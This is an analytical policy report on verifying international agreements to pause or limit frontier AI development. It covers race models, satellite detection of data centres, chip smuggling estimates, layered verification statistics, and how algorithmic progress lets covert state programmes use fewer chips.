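Built-in limits prevent most violations directly. But if one country finds a way around them, its rival's chips remain locked and h may be much higher. Suppose a successful bypass raises h to 90%, while a failed attempt leads to an even race. With v = 1.5 and d = 10%, a country would try the bypass if it thought the attempt had more than about a 60% chance of working. A software flaw that unlocked many chips at once would be especially dangerous. Aarne and Petrie conclude that states might be less willing to join an agreement with this weakness, even though built-in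 limits normally offer stronger control.

### Knowing how close the rival is

Verification may reveal how advanced a rival is as well as whether it has complied. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, studied how information about a rival's capability affects a race when there is no agreement. Two states with different research capabilities each choose a level of safety, which reduces their performance in the race by the same amount. The better performer is more likely to win. The winner deploys the technology, and its safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that harms both states. Winning safely is worth 1, disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth less the more hostile the states are.

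The effect of information depends on how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.5 in performance gives a 62% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% if it is 10.

Learning the rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Suppose decisiveness is 10 and each state considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. If both know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 0.2 in the model's solution, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If both know that one is ahead by 1, the leader chooses a safety level of about 0.90 and still wins about 89% of the time, and the chance of disaster falls to about 18%.

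On average across possible capabilities, the race is less dangerous when each state knows both states' capabilities than when it knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive. In that case, the harm from discovering a close rival outweighs the benefit of discovering a large gap. Uncertainty can also drive a race, as the American bomb project shows. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one.

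A large gap may be less reassuring if the country behind takes more risks to catch up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who were behind took more risks in a laboratory race. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reached a result more favourable to transparency. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At intermediate risk, racing and keeping pace with safety knowledge are both equilibria, and at high risk only keeping pace is.

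Pacing is harder to sustain if new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, states compete only once and cannot punish a violation later. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can respond when it sees its rival accelerate, so information supports restraint.

### Agreements that survive without verification

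An agreement may survive without verification if a country that cheats would lose benefits it cannot replace. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines such an agreement. The country that is behind stops its own research, while the leader continues and shares some of its older discoveries. In the basic version, each country sees whether the other keeps the agreement, and any violation restarts the race.

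Research costs money, produces discoveries at random and sometimes causes accidents that harm both countries. Either country might reach transformative AI, a breakthrough that brings lasting benefits to the winner and harm to the loser. Under the bargain, the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The follower receives useful technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents because only one is experimenting.

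Cooperation sometimes requires a gap between the leader and the follower that is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, cooperation works when the follower is two discoveries behind. If the follower is one behind, it prefers to try to overtake the leader, and if it is three or more behind, it poses too little threat for the leader to keep sharing.

Stafford and Trager then let the follower do research in secret. It can keep receiving the leader's technology, but it cannot openly use discoveries it is not supposed to have, and an accident would reveal the secret programme. For some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating and the leader refuses the deal. For others, the cost of research and the risk of accidents outweigh the small chance of winning, so the follower complies even though nobody can inspect it. Compliance is more likely when transformative AI is many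 periods away.

In another version, the follower cannot see whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader must share something on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but only for some parameter values. An unlucky leader may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell this from cheating.

Paying the follower to stop research is often less reliable than sharing technology with it, because the technological gap grows while the follower is stopped. Once the follower is too far behind to threaten the leader, the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the follower expects this, it may restart its research before the gap becomes too large. Sharing technology keeps the follower able to return to the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal.

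Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, asked when safe behaviour would spread if developers copied successful competitors. Each developer always takes safety precautions, always ignores them, or takes them at first and then copies its opponent's previous choice. A developer that ignores precautions moves faster and at lower cost, but risks a disaster that wipes out its own payoff. Monitoring may also detect the unsafe behaviour in any round, in which case the developer loses that round's benefits.

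In a short race, the final prize is so large that losing the benefits of one round hardly matters. If a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one, everyone would be better off taking precautions when the risk of disaster exceeds 33%, but evolution favours safety only above 78%, however often monitoring catches carelessness. Reciprocity does not help, because the careless developer has gained a winning lead by the time its opponent responds.

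In a long race, the benefits of each round matter more than the prize. With the paper's standard values, reciprocity is favoured over carelessness when the risk of disaster exceeds 25%, even if monitoring catches nobody. If monitoring catches half of all careless rounds, the threshold falls to about 17%.

However, reciprocity in this model still depends on information, because developers who reciprocate always know their opponent's previous choice, whatever the chance that monitoring will catch and penalise it. For a treaty, learning that choice is the difficult part. The result for short races would also change if inspectors could stop a careless developer from winning the prize instead of only taking away one round's benefits.

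### Where the models disagree

The models differ in what can happen after a breakout, which matters because weak verification is most useful when a country can still punish cheating that it discovers late. In the RAND model, a country that accelerates gains a better chance of developing AGI, but its rival can still respond if AGI does not arrive that round. In Aarne and Petrie's model, the two sides race after discovery, and the cheat's chance of winning depends on the size of its head start. In Gan's model, a breakout that nobody detects in time decides the contest.

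The models also differ on whether restraint by one country makes both safer. In the RAND model, the shared harm is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country gives up no safety by joining a race its rival has already started. In Gan's model, a second racer adds to the danger, which is why the threat to restart can fail to deter.

What verification must do depends on whether winning the race is worthwhile. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats loss of control as a cost to both countries that can exceed the value of a safe victory, and assumes that a country that races faces a 15% risk of catastrophe. In Gan's example, T is 0.8 times the value of full control. The table varies the value of full control but keeps a half share worth 2, so only T changes.

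| Value of full control | T | Confidence in the rival's restraint needed to hold back | Yearly detection needed if the rivalry continues | Timely detection needed if one breakout decides it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2.0 | 44% | None | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 80% | None | None |
| 4 | 3.2 | No level is enough | 2.5% | 32% |
| 5 | 4.0 | No level is enough | 5.3% | 50% |
| 7.5 | 6.0 | No level is enough | 12.3% | 70% |

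*All rows use C = 2.5, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, with no false alarms. The yearly figures assume δ = 0.95 and permanent racing after an alarm.*

When T is below 2.5, a country that is sure of its rival's restraint has no reason to cheat, so inspections can protect the pause through reassurance alone. Above 2.5, that certainty makes cheating more attractive. If inspections convinced the United States that China had stopped, it would know that a secret breakout would face no competition. Only the risk that China would discover the breakout in time could then deter the United States.

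## How visible large AI computing is

China's chance of discovering an American breakout in time, or America's of discovering a Chinese one, depends on how well the monitoring side can find undeclared data centres, account for the chips that could fill them, and check what the chips at declared sites are doing. Researchers have published evidence on all three tasks, but nobody has measured a detection or false-alarm rate for any of them. The values of p and q in the models are therefore assumptions, and the evidence can only suggest which values are plausible.

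### Finding data centres

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares satellite pictures of two sites with their owners' announcements and permits. In October 2024, Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Pictures from five months earlier show two fenced construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised to open the centre by the third quarter of 2025, but later moved completion of the initial phase to December 2026, which fits the pictures better.

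Large data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to complete, so a rival would have a long time to notice a new one built for a secret programme. The rival would still have to recognise it as a data centre. In May 2024, for example, the Ajman site consisted of two yards and some white storage units, which could have belonged to almost any building project.

The second site is Colossus, the data centre of the AI company xAI in Memphis, Tennessee. Permits allowed 15 temporary gas turbines there, but aerial pictures showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and a satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12. The pictures that exposed the violation came from a hired aeroplane flying over a publicly known site. A treaty partner would need permission to do the same over foreign territory.

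Epoch AI estimates a site's power use by counting and measuring its cooling units from above. For Colossus, this method gives 200 to 500 megawatts, and the published figure is 300. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that real cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate. Suppose a treaty limits a site to 300 megawatts. A site at the limit could produce an estimate of 600, so inspectors who wanted no false alarms would have to ignore estimates up to 600. But a site of 1,200 megawatts could also produce an estimate of 600. Used alone, the method can reliably detect a violation only when a site exceeds four times the limit.

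Local records narrow the range at American sites. In Memphis, the utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. A third substation of about the same size suggested another 150, which the utility later confirmed. A state hiding a site would not publish such figures.

Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. The Federation of American Scientists concludes that even very large data centres may look too generic for analysts to find from scratch, but it gives no detection rate. Epoch AI expects to miss obscure sites and many below 100 megawatts. In November 2025, its map covered an estimated 15% of the AI computing that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. A 100-megawatt site could hold about 67,000 chips, enough for a very large training run, if it had the same ratio of chips to power as Colossus, which has about 200,000 chips for its 300 megawatts.

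Thermal cameras might help, because a data centre's heat is harder to hide than its chips. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 takes thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution, but its use on data centres still needs to be researched. Government satellites may do better, though their performance is secret.

### Accounting for chips

A hidden data centre needs chips, and few factories can make the best ones. According to the United Nations science brief, a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, but tracking it afterwards is harder. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet smugglers have still moved large numbers of them.

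Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had reached China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing and 3% of the world's. One estimate of the total, based on court cases and press investigations into chips leaving legal channels, was about 530,000 after adjustment. Another, based on reports on the grey market inside China, where selling the chips is legal, was about 700,000.

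Known smuggling cases involve almost 300,000 chips. The total depends on what share of smuggling investigators discover, which Epoch AI had to assume. It chose a middle value of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The range starts at 10% and ends at 60% in some parts of its report and 80% in others. Without adjusting for false accusations, 300,000 known chips would imply a total of 375,000 if investigators discover 80% of smuggling, and 3 million if they discover 10%.

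Even if 25% were correct, it would not be a value for p, because it includes smuggling that came to light years later.

Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) put smuggling in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk's figure starts from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI used the CNAS method for the grey market. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude for its total for all Chinese computing. The two reasons are smuggling and the unknown amount of computing that Chinese companies use remotely, on machines that an inventory of chips inside China would miss.

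Smuggling cases have taken months or years to become public. In September 2026 C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that traces illicit trade, identified 50 shipments that had reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. By then the newest shipment was at least eight months old and the oldest at least two years and eight months. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy about 540 H100s at $25,000 each, or less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's middle estimate.

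Governments may learn of chip smuggling before the public. In the largest American case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company, and say at least $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department stopped shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public.

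A stock check can show that chips are unaccounted for without showing why. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or there may be an innocent explanation. Epoch AI's model allows for none having been smuggled.

An agreement between the two governments might do better than export controls, which Beijing does not help enforce. Each side could declare its chips, and a government that could not account for 50,000 of them would have to explain why. But a government hiding its own chips would need fewer smugglers and brokers, whose arrests have exposed many earlier shipments.

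Inspectors also have to account for a larger share of the world's chips as the total grows. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. To be sure that nobody was hiding 100,000 of them, inspectors would have had to account for 99.5% of the stock. If the stock grew tenfold, they would have to account for 99.95%.

### Checking declared chips

At declared sites, inspectors know where the chips are but still have to determine whether they are being used for permitted work. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for any use of thousands of chips over several months. If fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, with the others as backups in case it fails.

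| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | A log of what each chip ran | Unsolved technical problems and suppliers that one side may not trust |
| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not match the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Computing that the declared work does not explain | Checking samples probably requires a separate trusted cluster |
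| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff know about | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent accounts | Depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Violations at declared or hidden sites | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

The power meters help check whether a site has declared all its computing. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips and its meters imply that 95% of them are busy, while the declared work would occupy only 80%. The declared work then doesn't account for 1,500 busy chips. If the meters can be wrong by five percentage points, up to 500 busy chips could go unnoticed.

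Network records allow a more direct check. Inspectors could choose computations at random, have them repeated on another machine, and compare the results with the fingerprints that the gateway devices described earlier would collect. If 1% of the outputs came from undeclared work, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of including at least one such output.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard because the same AI program can give slightly different numbers each time it runs. Developers can force exact repetition, and the AI company Thinking Machines reports that this reduces performance by about 5%. A matching result proves only that the recorded program ran, so inspectors would still need a way to tell whether that program was training a forbidden model.

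Some schemes would periodically erase the machines' memory so that a secretly trained model could not build up there. In an initial test, the firm Amodo Design took about 24 hours to provably erase one rack, and apparently left more than 100 terabytes untouched. A delay that long would be expensive at a commercial data centre.

These tests cover single components, so they don't give values of p or q for a complete system that a state is trying to defeat. Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews for a working paper that was not formally peer reviewed. They expect that a determined state could get around the hardware layers until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but their effectiveness is unknown.

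Harack and colleagues also combine several methods, and they think such verification needs about five years of work. Supporters of a more recent plan are more optimistic.

### Plan A and the covert project

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes an agreement called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres. Each government's auditors could enter the other's data centres, and auditors at the factories would check that new chips went to licensed data centres too. Each country's research at the licensed sites would be largely open to the other.

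Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) reports the group's estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most of them sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and sales records would lead to many of the others. It also reports that the monitoring equipment could be ready in one to two years, much sooner than Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic estimate. Alexander wrote parts of the plan and has recommended grants to organisations building the equipment, so he is not a neutral judge of how soon it will work.

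The AI Futures Project estimates that China could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% range, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and it assumes that China prepares for a year before the agreement and that both governments act competently. A reader quotes the estimate in the discussion of the group's post *Additional research for Plan A*. The 1.5% left over in Alexander's account is slightly above the upper end of the range.

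These numbers are judgements. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. These numbers also describe the size of a hidden programme at the start, before any later attempt to find it, so they give no value for p. Alexander reports that the group calculated that a programme using 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. If so, even slow detection could be useful. If better methods let the programme advance faster on the same chips, there would be less time to respond.

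Past chip smuggling gives some reason to be cautious about Plan A's low estimate for a covert project. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips smuggled into China make up about 3% of the world's computing, more than twice the top of Plan A's range, even though American authorities were trying to stop the smuggling. The two figures measure different things, since China could declare smuggled chips under an agreement. But Plan A's estimate depends on records and inspections working much better than export controls have.

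### When layers multiply detection

Suppose each of six layers has a 20% chance of detecting a violation in a year and a 2% chance of a false alarm. If their results are independent, the chance that all six miss the violation is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Weak layers can therefore provide strong detection together, although adding layers also raises the chance of a false alarm.

| Arrangement | Violation detected | False alarm |
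|---|---|---|
| One layer | 20% | 2% |
| Six independent layers, any one raises the alarm | 74% | 11% |
| Six independent layers, at least two must agree | 34% | 0.6% |
| Six layers that all fail together half the time, any one raises the alarm | 48% | 11% |

Requiring two layers to agree cuts detection by more than half but false alarms by about 95%. In the last row, each layer still detects 20% of violations on average, but all the layers detect nothing in the same half of cases, perhaps because the programme is unusually secretive, and each detects 40% in the other half. This shared weakness cuts overall detection from 74% to 48%, and testing the layers one at a time would not reveal it.

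Whistleblowing has the same problem on a smaller scale. If each of 500 people in a secret programme independently had a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would be a 39% chance of at least one report. A government that chose all 500 for their loyalty, or housed them together under guard, would lower everyone's chance at once.

The greatest shared blind spot is an undeclared site. Taps and meters at declared sites reveal nothing about computing elsewhere, unless the same system also tracks where the chips go. Suppose the three hardware layers each detect 50% of violations at declared sites, the three layers that depend on people and intelligence each detect 10% of violations anywhere, and all six work independently. Together they detect 91% of violations at declared sites but only 27% at undeclared ones.

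A state that intends to cheat can choose where to do it, so the relevant figure is the 27% chance of finding a hidden site. Raising the detection rate of each hardware layer from 50% to 90% would bring detection at declared sites to 99.9% but would not make hidden sites easier to find. Money for better taps would be better spent on tracing chips and finding buildings.

### Routine anomalies

One objection to verification on this scale is that ordinary faults, such as failed chips, drifting meters and lost records, would overwhelm inspectors. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 samples a month at each of 100 declared sites, and ordinary faults cause a mismatch in one sample in 1,000. That would produce about 100 mismatches a month. If each took one team a week to investigate, they would occupy about 25 teams full-time and could delay the investigation of real violations.

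One reply is that random faults rarely repeat, so rerunning the computation on another machine would settle most mismatches without an investigation. Another is that a large forbidden run would produce many mismatches at one site. If undeclared work made up 2% of that site's samples, the monthly average would rise from one mismatch to about 21. Inspectors could therefore raise an alarm only when a site had eight or more mismatches in a month. If faults are independent, this rule would detect more than 99.9% of such violations within a month, with only about a 1% chance per year of a false alarm anywhere among the 100 sites.

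Faults are not always independent, though. A bad software update could cause dozens of mismatches at many sites in the same week, and a violation that began at the same time would be hard to distinguish from them until engineers had fixed the update. The calculation also assumes that inspectors know the normal fault rate, which they could learn only from a long trial at working data centres.

The objection applies more strongly to the search for hidden sites, because very few of the places to be searched would contain one. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, two of them secret data centres, and a program that analyses satellite images flags 90% of data centres and 1% of other buildings. It would wrongly flag about 100 buildings, and fewer than 2% of the buildings it flagged would be data centres. Inspectors allowed only a few visits a year could not check them all. The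 program is hypothetical, since the Federation of American Scientists calls automated detection primarily conceptual at present.

A second source of evidence would shorten the list. If electricity records ruled out 95 of the 100 innocent buildings but neither of the secret ones, about one in four of the buildings left would be a real violation, and a few visits might be enough. But a secret site with its own power supply might also drop off the list.

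## Algorithmic progress that leaves little trace

The secret site that inspectors must find can get smaller every year, because algorithmic progress reduces the computation needed for a given AI capability. Better methods let a violator do with a few racks of chips what once took a large data centre.

Algorithmic progress weakens a limit on computation because it reduces the number of operations needed to train a given model. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and prohibit keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, together outside monitored sites. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s perform about 2.5 × 10²³ operations a year, so they would need about four years to reach the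 upper limit. But if the computation needed falls to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and the same chips could train it in a little over five months.

According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), governments must keep lowering the limit at monitored sites as dangerous models need less compute to train, and violators can eventually train such models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. Barnett considers this loss of control almost impossible to reverse. Even if a government dismantles a data centre, researchers still know the training methods.

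### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation older and newer models needed to reach the same performance. The standard figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues found that the computation needed fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They studied pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, but takes it from a single 2024 study.

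Recent models suggest faster progress. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates a halt to the development of superintelligence, examined models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that reached that level with the least computation. The computation required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho now guesses about tenfold a year.

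Experiments on particular methods give lower figures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) accounts for progress of about 2.1-fold a year. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds about 1.6-fold in a public contest to train a small model as quickly as possible.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction in computation | Stated uncertainty | What it measures |
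|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95%) | Pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80%), for the coming year | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) | All stages of training; an informal guess |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | No single range | Known pretraining innovations as computing grew, 2012–2023 |
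| Gundlach | 1.6-fold | None given | A small model of fixed size with fixed data, 2019–2026 |

The highest figures are for catch-up progress, which is how quickly developers can match a capability that someone has already reached. One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's capability with 3% of its training computation. Analysts usually don't count the computation used to train the larger model, so part of the saving looks like better methods. Distillation would help a hidden programme match existing models but not surpass them.

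Better training data may also explain much of the measured progress. Epoch AI notes that data on recent models are scarce and that the statistical methods rest on doubtful assumptions. Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures of roughly three- to fourfold a year, but one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another comes from the falling prices of open models.

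### A hidden programme with 1% of the computation

Suppose a pause freezes the largest training run at its present size, and a hidden programme can afford 1% of that computation. To match the frozen frontier, it needs methods that are a hundred times as efficient. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, this takes:

t = ln 100 / ln g

| Yearly improvement (g) | Years to match the frozen frontier | Years to match ten times the frontier's computation |
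|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 11.4 | 17.0 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

A violator that matched the frontier would only have what its country may already have. The last column is closer to a breakout, although nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. The 20-fold row probably assumes too fast a rate for that column, because distillation cannot take a violator past the frontier.

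The calculation leaves out growth in hidden hardware. If the programme doubled its computing power each year while methods improved threefold each year, it would match the frontier in 2.6 years instead of 4.2. It could also run its chips for longer, or save computation by training an existing model further instead of training a new one from scratch.

Other omitted factors would slow the programme down. The historical rates reflect the work of thousands of researchers, many of whom published their results. A secret team would be smaller, and if other research stopped, it might have no outside discoveries to build on. Methods that work in small experiments may also fail in large training runs, and the team would have few chips to test them.

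### What researchers can discover on eight chips

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing researchers used in the original papers for 36 pretraining innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. Limiting total computation to the amount used to train the 2019 model GPT-2 would also have ruled out only about half.

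The draft treaty would allow eight H100s in an ordinary office without monitoring. They would draw about 12 kilowatts at the ratio of power to chips in the Colossus data centre. The hardware behind new innovations has roughly doubled each year, and Barnett calculates that the median would reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028 if this continued. Those chips would draw about 1.5 megawatts, far below the 100 megawatts under which Epoch AI expects its satellite survey to miss many sites.

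Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported, so he missed failed attempts and much of the later testing at larger scale. He also gave every innovation equal weight, although a few may account for most of the progress.

Gundlach and colleagues found evidence that a few changes account for most algorithmic progress. They compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, they estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early version of the transformer gave about a 350-fold gain in efficiency. That switch and a better balance between model size and training data made up 88% of the total gain they could explain, on a logarithmic scale.

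In small training runs, all the innovations from 2012 to 2023 that the study considered produced a combined gain of less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. This supports using the slowest row of the table for a programme whose hardware does not grow. But 1% of a current frontier run is larger than the study's 2023 training budget. A hidden programme could therefore use known large-scale methods, but without more chips it would gain less from them each year than the historical trend suggests.

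Their experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ operations, and Epoch AI criticises them for extrapolating the results to runs around 100,000 times as large. The experiments also did not test improvements in data or later stages of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because computing power was growing. Under a lasting limit on computing power, they might look for methods that work better in small runs.

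The transformer took little computing to discover, but most of its benefit depends on scale. Its inventors trained the models in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight chips, whose combined speed was less than a tenth of one H100's. Inspectors looking for large clusters would have missed the invention, but they would have had a better chance of noticing it later, when developers used it to train much larger models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the largest advances needed a lot of computing to develop and validate.

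If most valuable methods work well only on large clusters, tracking chips can still catch a violator when it tries to use its discoveries. But if researchers can find methods that work well on small clusters, the violator may never need a site large enough to attract attention.

### Watching the researchers

Another approach is to monitor research itself. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers three kinds of violator: secret national projects, established AI companies that usually obey the law, and academics or small groups working on their own. Companies can declare their work and admit inspectors, but inspectors may not know that a secret project exists.

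The study lists 28 possible mechanisms, some of which still need development.

| Target | Number | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, searches | Small research projects leave few physical traces |
| Declared organisations | 12 | AI review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans | Work elsewhere stays hidden |
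| Declared chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, scans of AI outputs | Unmonitored chips escape the checks |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Preventing the spread of capable models, algorithms and data | Little evidence that existing projects have stopped |

Scher suggests checking the code of every training run on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might make a discovery on eight chips, but exploiting it in a declared data centre would risk exposure. This check does not address secret data centres, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

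Perhaps tens of thousands of people are worth monitoring. This is a rough estimate, and the number could be anywhere from thousands, counting only technical staff at leading companies, to tens of millions, counting every software engineer. In a small field, it would be harder to recruit leading researchers without anyone noticing their absence.

Interviews, like searches for hidden data centres, would produce mostly false alarms. If 100 of 30,000 researchers worked on a secret project, and interviewers flagged 60% of those 100 and 5% of the others, only about 4% of the flagged researchers would be working on it. Scher includes polygraphs on the list but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening. A suspicious interview would be more useful as a reason to check someone's work than to accuse them.

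Automated research could remove the people on whom this monitoring depends. Developers can copy AI systems easily, and a model that took 10,000 chips or more to train may run on only a few. A project staffed by AI would have fewer potential whistleblowers and would not need to recruit many experts. However, governments could monitor AI systems more closely than they monitor people, and with fewer legal and moral objections, if they first found the chips running those systems.

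AI systems that do research might also speed up their own improvement. If efficiency rose threefold in the first year, ninefold in the second and 27-fold in the third, the hidden programme would gain its hundredfold improvement in about 2.4 years instead of 4.2. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress mattered more than all the other inputs combined. The model leaves out possible shortages of computing for experiments and training, which could be severe in a small hidden programme.

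### Restricting research or publishing it

A ban on research that improves general AI capabilities would address algorithmic progress directly. Barnett thinks a pause would probably need some restrictions on research to last more than a few months. But a government that refuses inspectors access to its military data centres may also refuse access to classified research, even if it has nothing to hide. Officials would also struggle to predict which permitted research might lead to a forbidden advance, and some might use the rules to suppress political opponents or legitimate science.

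Supporters can reply that a ban can slow progress without stopping every experiment. In an informal and speculative estimate, Scher expects criminal penalties and lost investment to reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If a tenfold cut in effort slowed progress tenfold, a hundredfold gain would take 42 years instead of 4.2. The slowdown would be smaller if researchers often duplicate one another's work. If progress were proportional to the square root of effort, for example, the same gain would take about 13 years. The estimate is less reassuring about governments than about companies and academics, because a state running its own secret project could exempt its researchers from the penalties.

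Plan A's open research is nearly the opposite approach. Outsiders could see training code and experimental results, and governments could then agree to ban work they considered dangerous. The blog Planned Obsolescence argues that this would make rules easier to write and violations easier to spot. Open research would also destroy much of the value of companies' trade secrets and require the United States to give up a large part of its lead. The blog suggests independent audits as a more likely alternative, though they would reveal less.

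Publication also gives secret projects better methods, but it gives them to both countries, so neither gains a lead from the published work. Suppose open research improves efficiency threefold a year, and a secret team's own discoveries add a further 1.2-fold improvement each year. The team achieves a hundredfold improvement in 3.6 years, but after three years its methods are only 1.7 times as efficient as the published ones.

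If a ban stopped all the open research and left the secret team improving 1.2-fold a year, the hundredfold gain would take 25 years. But if one government broke the ban and secretly kept improving its methods threefold a year, they would be 27 times as efficient as its rival's after three years. A ban is better if governments can enforce it against themselves, but otherwise publication does more to prevent a large secret lead.

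### Fewer chips or lower thresholds

Limiting hardware further would give inspectors more time without requiring them to judge research. Cutting a hidden programme's computing power tenfold would delay its task by 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, and by 1.3 years if it grew sixfold. The cut would also make it harder for the programme to test methods whose benefits depend on scale.

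Lower limits cover many more people. A limit of 16 chips already affects some universities and businesses, and a much lower one would require governments to track equipment in ordinary offices. Barnett expects controlling computing to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. A hardware limit can therefore delay the problem, but the delay is most useful if governments also slow research.

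Governments could instead lower the training threshold as methods improve, which Scher and colleagues' draft allows. If a threshold of 10²⁴ operations were divided by three each year, it would be about 1.1 × 10²³ after two years. But if secret methods had improved tenfold a year, the threshold would need to be 10²², so the official one would be about eleven times too high. Frequent revision does not fix this, because regulators can adjust only for progress they know about.

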